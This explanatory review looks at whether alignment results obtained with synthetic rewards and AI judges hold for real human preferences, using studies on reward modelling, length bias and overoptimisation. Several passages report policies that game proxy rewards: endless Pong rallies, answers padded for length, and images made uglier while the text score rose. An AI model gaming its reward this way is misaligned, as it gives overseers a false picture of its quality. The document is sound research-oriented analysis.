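# Do alignment results obtained with synthetic rewards hold for real human preferences?

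## What is a synthetic reward, and what does it mean for a result to carry over?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. A person picks the better of two chatbot answers, or of two clips of a simulated robot. Training on thousands of these choices moves the system towards behaviour that people prefer. RLHF suits goals that nobody can write as a formula but most people recognise when they see them, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip.

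Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often test RLHF methods without them. A *synthetic reward* is any signal that replaces human judgment in such an experiment. It can be as simple as a word count or as elaborate as the ratings of a language model role-playing a particular person. The experiment shows how a method behaves with the synthetic reward, but researchers want to know how it would behave with human judgments.

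### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled an older idea up to Atari games and simulated robots. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The *policy*, meaning the model in training, seen as a rule that produces responses or actions, generates some behaviour. A person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.
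2. Fit a reward model. A second network learns to give each clip a number, its reward, so that the clips people chose tend to score higher than the clips they rejected.
3. Optimise the policy. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.

The steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour. When the experimenters instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. The signal a policy maximises is therefore a *proxy reward*, an imperfect substitute for what people want. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

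Fitting a reward model to choices takes an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(a) and R(b) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when the first option's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% when it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess convert a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training then looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable.

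A more general version adds a *rationality coefficient*, β:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(βR(a)) / (exp(βR(a)) + exp(βR(b)))

The coefficient β measures how closely a person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β approaches infinity the person always chooses the response with the higher reward. If that response leads by 1, it is chosen 52.5% of the time when β is 0.1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier work often left β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. In their simulations, setting β too high harmed reward learning far more than setting it too low. When β is too high, the algorithm treats a person's mistakes as evidence about their goal and assigns high probability to the wrong reward.

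β describes mistakes that become rare as the gap between two responses widens. People also make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed in addition a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the choice. Neither term describes a steady lean in one direction, such as a weakness for long answers.

### What stands in for the person

The simplest stand-in is a written rule, which gives a *programmatic reward*. Christiano and colleagues used human raters but also ran a "synthetic oracle" that always preferred the clip with the higher score in the underlying task. For text, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The preferred response is the poem that obeys the constraint, which a program can check without judging the poem's quality.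 Some rules include deliberate faults. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for control tasks, starts with a simulated rater that always chooses correctly and adds one human fault at a time, such as answering wrongly in one case out of ten or giving too much weight to the end of a clip.

A *gold reward model* is a fixed reward model used in place of human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

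A prompted language model can also label the data, acting as a *simulated annotator*. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated annotators for *AlpacaFarm* using commercial models and varied prompts. They randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency.

A *simulated user* takes over more of the person's role, since it holds the conversation and may also rate it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, gave the language model GPT-4o a real participant's profile, including demographics and a self-description of values. In one condition, GPT-4o ranked four transcripts of that participant's own conversations. In another, it talked to all four chatbots itself and then ranked them, so it had to reproduce what the person would say as well as what they would like.

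A reward is *semi-synthetic* when researchers build it partly from human data, typically by fitting a reward model to human labels and then treating that model as the truth. For example, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a training algorithm that needs fewer than 20,000 choices to match what a conventional one achieves with 200,000. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all of those choices and also scored the finished policies. The reward model is much larger than the policies it judges, so its choices are more complex than anything those policies could produce. The DeepMind team expects this to make the results "more likely to carry over to real human choices". The reward model's size does make it hard to imitate, but is weaker evidence that its errors resemble human ones.

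Two experiments can use the same kind of stand-in but make different assumptions about how people choose. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, which corresponds to an infinite β. Asghari and colleagues sampled each choice from the Bradley–Terry probabilities with β = 1, so the simulated human sometimes picked the lower-scoring response.

### Why researchers use them

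The most obvious reason to use synthetic rewards is cost. Dubois and colleagues paid $6 per 1,000 simulated labels, about a fiftieth of the price of crowdworkers. Lambert describes $500,000 as a smaller contract for human preference data, delivered over six weeks, and says popular fields such as coding are booked weeks ahead. Labels also work best on responses from the current model or a close relative, so a laboratory comparing several training methods may have to buy new labels for each one. Human feedback is not always this expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, but their raters watched clips of a second or two and needed no expertise.

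A written rule or a fixed reward model is also repeatable, because it gives every laboratory the same verdict on the same pair. Prompted language models are somewhat less consistent. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five models three times each on about 500 pairs, and the models gave the same verdict all three times on 81% to 100% of pairs.

The most important scientific reason to use a synthetic reward is probably that researchers can measure it exactly at any point in training. A real person's reward function is hidden, and only their choices are visible. Gao and colleagues wanted to trace how true quality changes under optimisation, which takes many measurements of small differences, and they judged that human labels for this would cost too much. Their results therefore describe quality as scored by the gold reward model rather than by people.

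### Internal validity, external validity and what can carry over

An experiment has *internal validity* to the degree that it establishes cause and effect within its own set-up, and *external validity* to the degree that its conclusion holds elsewhere, with other people, models or tasks. Experiments with synthetic rewards tend to have high internal validity, because the researcher can hold everything except the training method fixed and repeat the run many times. Controlling the simulation more tightly does not establish whether the conclusion still holds when real people's preferences replace the synthetic reward.

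In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) discuss four kinds of validity taken from the social sciences. They would classify this problem differently, as one of *construct validity*, which concerns whether an experiment measures what its question was about. They think that replacing the outcome researchers care about with a cheaper one mainly threatens this kind of validity. On this view, an experiment that rewards length instead of human approval has found a real effect on the wrong quantity. The distinction helps with diagnosis, but both problems call for the same check, which is to run the comparison with people.

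The right check depends on which part of a result someone intends to use. At least four things may carry over, and some can carry over when others don't.

*Label agreement* is the share of comparisons on which the stand-in and people choose the same response, and it is easy to measure. For *PanicToCalm* (2025), a counselling agent for panic attacks, three experts judged 50 pairs of responses, and their majority vote matched GPT-4o's choice on 88% of them. With only 50 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 76% to 94%. More importantly, we can't tell from this figure whether the six pairs on which they disagreed had anything in common.

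*The quality of the trained policy* is an absolute quantity, such as the share of responses that people would accept. Even a fairly good judge gives a distorted estimate of it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If a system is right in a fraction θ of cases, its expected score from this judge is 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ), or 0.3 + 0.6θ. A system that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. Both scores are wrong, but the better system still scores higher.

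Somebody choosing between two training algorithms mostly needs to know which is better. For that, *ranking agreement* is enough, which means that the stand-in and people put the methods in the same order. Dubois and colleagues made this their criterion of success. Rankings have held before even when scores changed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same.

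Rankings do not always carry over so well. Han and Kim had their five language models re-judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous systems. Every model had low agreement with individual votes, with a median Cohen's κ of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the order of the nine systems, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones), ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some of the low κ comes from the users' votes, since only one person voted on each pair. These models were judging finished systems, but when the stand-in also supplies the training signal, a policy can learn to exploit its errors, which is another possible source of error in the ranking.

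Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises and then falls as optimisation against a proxy continues. The shape of this result might carry over to people even if the peak came earlier or later. A developer could use it to decide whether to watch for overoptimisation without trusting any of the numbers.

### An invented example: bias against noise

In an invented example, people compare the responses of two training methods on 1,000 pairs and prefer method A on 550 of them. Two simulators then judge the same pairs. The first disagrees with people on only 100 pairs, but each time it picks B where people picked A, because B writes longer answers and the simulator overrates length. The second disagrees with people on 35% of pairs, at random.

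| | People | Length-biased simulator | Noisy simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement with people | – | 90% | 65% |
| Wins for A | 550 | 450 | about 515 |
| Wins for B | 450 | 550 | about 485 |
| Better method | A | B | A |

The simulator with 65% agreement picks the right method, but the one with 90% does not. Random errors flip some of each method's wins. The noisy simulator counts 65% of A's 550 wins correctly and credits A with 35% of B's 450, for an expected total of 357.5 + 157.5 = 515. In general, a random error rate of e multiplies the expected margin by 1 − 2e, which reduces it here from 100 to 30 and cannot reverse it if e is below one half.

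The noisy count can still be wrong by chance in any one run. Its standard deviation is about 15, so roughly one run in six would end in a tie or with B ahead. With 10,000 pairs and the same proportions, that happens less than once in a thousand runs. The biased simulator, however, gives B 55% of the wins at any sample size, so a larger experiment only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Published work also shows that judges that agree with humans equally often can differ in how well they recover the human ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all matched human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. Judges whose errors clustered on pairs with a large difference in quality were much worse at recovering the human ranking than judges whose errors were spread evenly. In Han and Kim's data, Haiku and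 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reliably pick the system humans preferred in 22 of 23 pairs, often fewer than human voters needed. Luna did not reliably pick that system in 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size Han and Kim could test, up to 100 verdicts.

Adding more simulated annotators reduces random noise, but does much less to reduce bias when their biases are correlated. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers twelve judges whose individual biases have a correlation of 0.9, as those of models with similar training data might. Averaging the judges cuts random noise to 0.29 of a single judge's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

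Arbuzov notes that a bias which raises every model's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, and only a bias towards particular models can alter it. If A and B had written answers of equal length, the first simulator's bias towards long answers would not have affected which one won. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when a training method changes the feature that the stand-in overrates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds a related problem when researchers apply the same statistical correction for judge error to two models on which the judge errs differently. The comparison can then rank the wrong model higher with high apparent confidence.

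Noise is more harmful in training than in this example, where the simulators are used only for scoring. Lee and colleagues found that the algorithms they tested often did poorly when the simulated teacher gave wrong labels. If one method tolerates such errors better than another, a comparison using error-free labels can favour the method that would do worse with real raters.

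## How often are alignment methods tested without people?

Two literature reviews, from 2023 and 2026, describe a field that relies heavily on stand-ins for human judgment. Neither counts how many papers train on a programmatic reward or how many skip human evaluation, so they give no overall rate, but they do show which way practice has moved.

Any count depends on what "without people" means. Researchers can leave people out of producing the training signal, evaluating the finished system, or both. A study that trains on simulated preferences and then asks a hundred people to compare the results gives much stronger evidence about human preferences than one that uses the same simulator throughout.

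### The 2023 review

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on fitting language models to human preferences and values. They searched paper titles in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for computational linguistics, and in the language section of a preprint server. A title needed at least two keywords from a list that included "human", "feedback", "alignment" and "preferences". After removing duplicates, they had 175 papers. Two reviewers read the abstracts and introductions, kept 57 papers, and added 38 more from the references in those papers. The search ended on 17 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT.

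Of the 95 papers, 72 train or align a model, 14 evaluate existing models, and 9 predict people's preferences from sources such as social media. Fifty of those 72 use large language models, and the other 22 predate them.

For each paper, Kirk and colleagues recorded whether the feedback was stated explicitly by people, implied by people's behaviour, generated by a model, or some combination. They did not publish totals for this field, but their citations give a rough idea. They cite 12 of the 50 papers (24%) when discussing reinforcement learning from "indirect" feedback, where nobody asks people which output they prefer.

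Several of those 12 used classifiers trained on crowdworkers' labels, which makes their rewards semi-synthetic, and at least one inferred approval from the emotion in real people's messages. Only about five used an automatic text metric or a word list, the closest match to a programmatic reward. The citations are examples, not a full tally, so the true numbers could be higher.

People are more often involved at the evaluation stage. Almost all of the 50 papers used crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both. Kirk and colleagues write that even papers with indirect or simulated feedback "usually conduct a human evaluation stage". They give three examples but don't count how many papers did this.

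Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, GPT-2, to avoid toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. They used an automatic score for each goal, both to train the model and to measure misalignment. The results show that training improved the scores, but not that a reader would prefer the resulting text.

The human evaluations were often small. In most of the papers, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and some teams employed fewer than 25 evaluators. In at least 13 papers, the authors did part of the work themselves, from writing prompts to judging outputs. In Scheurer et al. (2022), two authors supplied the feedback and two others carried out the human evaluation. A paper can therefore count as "tested with people" when only a few colleagues gave their opinions. Only nine of the 50 papers documented their workforce well, for example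 with a demographic breakdown.

This sample probably understates the use of synthetic rewards in alignment research as a whole. The reviewers excluded image models, games and simulated robots, and control research relies mainly on synthetic labellers. The reviewers also required each paper to be about human preferences or values, so a paper that optimised a formula without mentioning people was unlikely to qualify.

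### From people to AI judges

Simulated feedback predates chatbots, and few of the 22 earlier papers in the 2023 review by Kirk and colleagues used direct human feedback. A common substitute was to score a machine translation by its similarity to an existing human translation. Other researchers wrote rules that rewarded a dialogue system for the length or tone of its replies. By 2023, researchers were using more direct human feedback, which Kirk and colleagues welcomed as an improvement on simulated users and automatic metrics.

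Song (2026) reports in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that early RLHF depended on human judgments, but recent work increasingly uses language models instead, which are cheaper and less variable. Label quality is another argument for the change, because human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, according to Song, and this limits what a model can learn from their labels.

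The argument from quality is stronger for tasks that have a right answer. When two raters disagree about whether a program works, at least one of them is wrong, so a more reliable judge is an improvement. But two raters who prefer different poems may both be reporting their taste accurately, and an AI judge that always gives the same verdict removes their disagreement from the data without resolving it.

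AI labels can also serve two purposes that a count would need to separate. They can be the intended training signal or a substitute for human raters. They are the intended signal in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an off-the-shelf language model compares responses, in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model critiques and labels responses according to written principles, and in self-rewarding training, where the policy judges its own outputs. The developers of these methods make no prediction about what would happen with human labels, but they still need evidence that people like the finished model. Asghari and colleagues used their reward model as a substitute for human raters, so their result depends on how well that model imitates them, in a way that an RLAIF result does not.

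Song's practical advice suggests that working without new human labels has become normal. Song covers five common situations, including low-budget chatbots, mathematical reasoning, creative writing and safety training, and specifically calls for new human judgments in none of them. For the judging stage, Song recommends existing labels, programs that check answers, language models, or separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

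This is evidence about what an expert reviewer considers standard, not a measurement of what researchers do. The review's table of 41 alignment methods covers features such as where the responses come from and whether the judge scores whole answers or single steps, but it has no column for who or what did the judging.

A raw count of papers without human raters could mislead. Song recommends using compilers or known answers for mathematics and code. A compiler does not imitate anyone's preferences, so leaving people out may do little harm to a paper on code generation, though it would greatly weaken one on bedside manner.

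### Five recent papers

Three papers show what the human part of a study can look like. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to render requested words correctly, for example on a signpost. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (Jang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) takes models that label every pixel of an image and adapts them to specialised material such as medical and satellite images. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, an assistant that questions a user and writes down their tastes as a list of rules.

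The table compares these with the *PanicToCalm* counselling agent and Asghari and colleagues' training algorithm. The five papers are hand-picked for variety, so they illustrate current practice but cannot show how common any of it is.

| Paper | What supplied the preferences | What judged the finished system |
|---|---|---|
| *PanicToCalm* (2025) | GPT-4o, playing a client during a panic attack | GPT-4o; Gemini 2.0; six people, three with counselling backgrounds and three with experience of panic or anxiety disorders |
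| Han and colleagues (2026) | A text-recognition program | The same type of text-recognition score; three other automatic metrics; one of the authors, on 30 prompts |
| Jang and colleagues (2026) | An oracle that chooses between two labellings of an image region | Overlap with the benchmark's reference labels |
| Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) | Simulated user feedback, derived from the correct answers in each dataset | Accuracy against those answers; a user study with 30 participants |
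| Asghari and colleagues (2026) | A reward model trained on human feedback | The same reward model |

### Which human checks test the main claim?

The value of a human check depends on what the paper claims. A claim that one training method produces better models than another requires people to compare models trained each way, while a claim that a method will work with human feedback requires people to supply the feedback. Asking people whether the synthetic labels look right tests neither claim, although it can show that a simulator is unusable before anyone trains a model with it.

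The counselling study includes checks on both the labels and the finished model. To create the labels, GPT-4o rated candidate replies for empathy and directiveness, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated replies formed a training pair. The full set of 19,103 pairs also included choices about when to move to the next stage of counselling. The 88% agreement with three experts comes from just 50 pairs.

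The experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.42 on what appears to be Cohen's κ. Adding GPT-4o as a fourth rater barely changed the score (0.44), so GPT-4o seems to have agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with one another. This is reasonable evidence that the labels are plausible. However, the best and worst of several replies are easier to tell apart than a typical pair, so agreement may be lower on close calls. The experts also judged which reply was more appropriate, whereas GPT-4o played the client.

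*PanicToCalm*'s more important claim is that training on these preferences improved the counsellor. Compared with the same model before preference training, the final version's score for calming the client rose from 3.72 to 3.99 out of 5, and its score for empathy rose from 4.74 to 4.93. GPT-4o gave these scores and had also supplied the training labels. To address this, the paper repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.0 as both client and judge, and Gemini also rated the version with preference training higher. This makes it less likely that the counsellor had merely learned GPT-4o's preferences, but it may have learned preferences that the two language models share.

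The six human judges never compared the two versions, though doing so could have settled the matter. They compared the final model with three other systems, including GPT-4o instructed to act as a counsellor. Judges with counselling backgrounds preferred the final model to GPT-4o by 66% to 30%, while those with lived experience were about evenly split, at 41.7% to 42.3%. The comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to use the counsellor. But the model's advantage over the other systems might come entirely from its training on more than 8,000 example dialogues, which took place before any training on simulated preferences.

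Han and colleagues asked a more relevant question but collected weaker evidence. For each prompt, they generated 64 images and used a text-recognition program to pick a winner and a loser. The program checks only the words in the picture, so a model can earn a high reward with an ugly image. This happened with FlowDPO, an existing method that trains directly on the winning and losing images. FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70, but the score from HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer, fell from 8.68 to 6.83. The team's own method raised the text score to 0.87 and the HPSv3 score to 9.46.

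Han and colleagues mainly claim that their new method improves the reward without making the images look worse. They tested this directly by collecting human judgments of visual quality, which they sensibly kept separate from judgments of text accuracy. But the only judge was one of the paper's authors, who knew which result would support the paper and may have recognised the look of each method's images. The test also used only 30 prompts, too few to separate methods of similar quality.

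Better human evidence would have been useful here because the automatic scores do not agree on which method is best. Averaged over all four metrics, the new method improved on the original model by 16.0%, while a simpler method that just continues training on the winning images improved on it by 13.1%. One of the four metrics is text accuracy, which both methods were trained to improve. Without it, the simpler method did better, with an average gain of about 9.0% compared with about 5.5% for the new method.

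In the segmentation study, Jang and colleagues want to spare specialists from outlining every object by hand. Their method generates several labellings of the same image, finds a region where they conflict, and has a specialist choose the better of two labellings there. In the experiments, an oracle made these choices instead. The final scores compare the model's output with reference labels on separate test images, so they are good evidence that such choices can improve the model. Whether the method would save specialists time also depends on whether they would make similar choices.

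Jang and colleagues found that their method still worked when some of the preferences were wrong. How far this result applies to human annotators depends on whether those errors resemble human errors, which may cluster at ambiguous boundaries.

Of the five papers, Hyk and Saisubramanian's comes closest to testing its main claim with people. In their automated experiments, a simulated user accepted or corrected each decision according to the dataset's answer key. Real users don't always know the right answer and can tire of giving it, so this setup is generous to a system that learns from conversation. Their system, CLIPR, had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, though on one its lead was only 83.3% to 82.8%.

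Hyk and Saisubramanian then ran a study with 30 participants, who answered the system's questions in their own words. CLIPR again did better than the alternatives, and participants rated it as less effort than a method that continually asks for feedback. The simulation could count calls to a language model, but it could not measure how much effort people felt they were making. Real conversations also expose small errors of interpretation. When one participant asked the assistant to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, CLIPR recorded the rule as no caffeinated drinks after lunch.

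## What can length, keyword and other rule-based rewards show?

Of all synthetic rewards, written rules are the least like human judgement, but they are the easiest to understand because anyone can read a rule and work out why one response scored higher than another. Researchers use them to test whether a training method optimises the reward it is given, and to study what a policy does when that reward is wrong in a known way.

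### How the rules work

The simplest rules reward a surface feature, such as the number of words in a response or the presence of a keyword. Other rules check whether an answer is correct. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) used such checks to train language models on maths and code. For each maths problem, a program extracted the model's final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For each coding problem, another program ran the model's code and gave a reward of 1 only if the code passed every test within the time limit. Researchers call training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

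Answer checks can also be wrong, because a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a form that the checking program does not recognise. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern systems often combine exact matching with symbolic simplification to reduce this problem. Such errors can be rare. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), correctly reasoned but misformatted answers made up 1.8% of the base model's output on a standard maths test, and at most 0.8% after training.

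A more serious limitation is that answer checks don't measure how well a model handles open-ended requests. *Where and What to Reward?* compares several ways of training the same model, some with answer checks and some with learned reward models. All raised accuracy on the maths test, from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. But on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, runs with nearly identical accuracy on checkable problems scored from 29.9 to 61.2. AlpacaEval's judge is a language model, so these scores are not human preferences either. Still, a researcher who saw only the maths results would have thought the training methods were about equally good.

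### Comparing algorithms when the true reward is known

Rule-based rewards are most convincing as a test of optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a simpler alternative to the usual RLHF procedure, and used a rule-based reward to test it. DPO trains the policy directly on people's choices, without a reward model or the reinforcement learning step, which typically uses an algorithm called PPO. For each pair of responses, it raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments for the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly.

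DPO and PPO both try to maximise the same quantity:

average reward − k × KL distance

The *KL distance* measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting model. Each response that the trained policy writes has one probability under the trained policy and another under the starting model. The KL distance is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. It is 0 if the two models are identical. At a distance of 3, the trained policy is typically about 20 times as likely as the starting model to produce the responses it writes. The constant k sets how strongly training penalizes this distance. A policy can usually get more reward by moving further, so a fair comparison has to show how much reward each algorithm gets at a given distance.

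Rafailov and colleagues trained models to complete IMDb film reviews so that they came out positive. In place of human judgments, they used an existing sentiment classifier, which estimates the probability that a text is positive. Of any two completions, the one with the higher score was always labeled as preferred. The classifier is a trained model, but it works like a rule here because its score is correct by definition. Across 22 training runs, they varied the algorithm and the limit on how far the policy could move from the starting model. Every 100 steps, they measured the true reward, which is the classifier's score, and the KL distance. DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance.

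DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Ordinary PPO could have lost because its learned reward model was wrong, but this version didn't use one. Since both algorithms have the same objective, the gap must come from how well each one optimised it in practice, which includes how well the researchers had tuned PPO. An experiment with human raters could not have isolated the optimiser this way, because a person's true reward is hidden.

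The test does not show how well DPO works with human preferences. The classifier measures only how positive a review is, and a positive review can still be badly written. Its labels also lack the errors that human raters make.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained both algorithms on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time across 272 responses, so DPO's advantage did hold for people on this task. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries only 47% of the time when the prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, but 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which was more concise. With the first prompt, a study without human judges would have ranked PPO above DPO.

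### Training on length alone

A deliberately crude reward can also serve as a control. RLHF tends to make responses longer, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, wanted to know how much of its apparent benefit comes from length. They trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains synthetic preferences between chatbot replies. They then repeated the training with a rule in place of the learned reward model:

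reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A response of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1 and one of 78 tokens earns 0.5, regardless of content.

The table shows how often AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred each policy to the starting model, and the average length of each policy's responses in tokens. Each figure comes from 500 test prompts.

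| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Trained on a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Starting model, longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on preferences on WebGPT, RLCD and Stack. To see why, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses of similar length and measured how much the learned reward had risen within each group. Improvements within groups accounted for 2% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

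The reward models favoured longer responses much more strongly than the labels they were trained on did. Always choosing the longer response matches just 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model matched only 61.5% of the labels.

However, the simulated annotators were not simply choosing longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone wrote shorter responses than the longest-of-eight method (118 tokens against 141) but won more often. Removing the KL penalty lengthened the WebGPT responses but lowered the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, which would take the policy far from its starting point, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

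If a reward that ignores content achieves the same win rate as a reward model fitted to preferences, we can't conclude from that win rate that the policy has learned much about those preferences. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the evaluation, but much weaker evidence that people would find the two policies equally good, since all the judges in the table were language models. Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may be biased towards length.

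Preference training does not have to rely on length. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the standard policy, and beat it in 57% of comparisons. The same correction on RLCD produced a policy that won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

### Building a rule that tracks a gold reward model

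Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, studied what else a rule needs. They wrote a rule, trained a policy on it, and checked whether the score from a gold reward model rose along with the rule's own score, a method they call "reverse reward engineering". The rule failed if the gold score fell while the rule's score rose.

Their full rule treats two kinds of request differently. For open-ended requests, such as how to make a good first impression, it multiplies three numbers:

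- the number of words divided by 100
- the share of three-word sequences in the response that are unique, which penalises repetition
- the response's relevance to the request, as measured by a text-retrieval model.

A 200-word response with 90% unique sequences and a relevance score of 0.8 would receive a reward of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. For questions with a constrained answer, such as how many films are in a series, the reward increases with similarity to a reference answer instead of length, and there is still a penalty for repetition. GPT-4 sorted the requests into these two kinds, and Kim and Seo agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

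They built the rule up one part at a time and trained with each version for up to 5,000 steps on two datasets. With length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell, a clear case of overoptimisation. Adding a penalty for repetition made the fall smaller. Adding relevance kept the gold score rising on one dataset, and the full rule kept it rising on both. With other starting models and 10,000 steps, the gold score still rose overall but levelled off. This happened after about 5,000 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 2,000 for a 13-billion-parameter one.

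These results limit what we can conclude from the length-only experiment by Singhal and colleagues. According to Kim and Seo, the training lasted at most 400 steps, so it may have stopped before the harm from rewarding length appeared.

The gold reward model, StarlingRM-34B, was trained on AI feedback, and the other judges were also language models. The policy trained on length alone improved on one benchmark and got worse on another. On Vicuna-Bench, where GPT-4 judges responses to chatbot requests, it scored 67.5 against the starting model's 50 and beat policies trained on two published reward models. On MT-Bench, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge, its score fell from 3.9 to 3.4. On a third set of prompts, its responses averaged 351 tokens, up from 126, and GPT-4 classed almost a quarter of their sentences as irrelevant.

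In one set of experiments, training directly on StarlingRM, the gold reward model, also made the policy worse at other tasks. This policy won 44.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, more than the 37.2% for the policy trained on the full rule, but its score on a broad collection of other language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3. The full rule left that score at 34.9. People who use a chatbot for such tasks might well prefer the policy with the lower win rate. Kim and Seo acknowledge that StarlingRM may not accurately reflect true preferences. Their experiments identify features that raise its score, but a study with people would still be needed to confirm that the same features matter to them.

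### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting a length penalty from the score of a reward model that overrates length can push the policy towards a different fault that the reward model also overrates. This new fault may not be visible in the data used to check the correction.

Suppose, for example, that a model can give a long careful answer, a short careful answer or a short overconfident one. The two careful answers are equally good, and the overconfident one is bad. The reward model gives each careful answer 4 points, but it wrongly adds 2 points to the long one for its length and gives the overconfident answer 6. Researchers then remove the length bonus.

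The policy that maximises average reward minus k times KL distance has a known form. It writes each response with a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / k)

With k = 0.5, a lead of 2 points multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(4), or about 55. The results below are rounded to whole percentages.

| Type of answer | Share before training | Original reward | Share after training on it | Corrected reward | Share after training on it |
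|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, careful | 50% | 6 | 96% | 4 | 33% |
| Short, careful | 49% | 4 | 2% | 4 | 32% |
| Short, overconfident | 1% | 6 | 2% | 6 | 36% |

With the original reward, long careful answers displace all others because they are both common and highly rewarded. After the correction, only overconfident answers can still score more than 4 points, and the share of bad answers rises from 2% to 36%.

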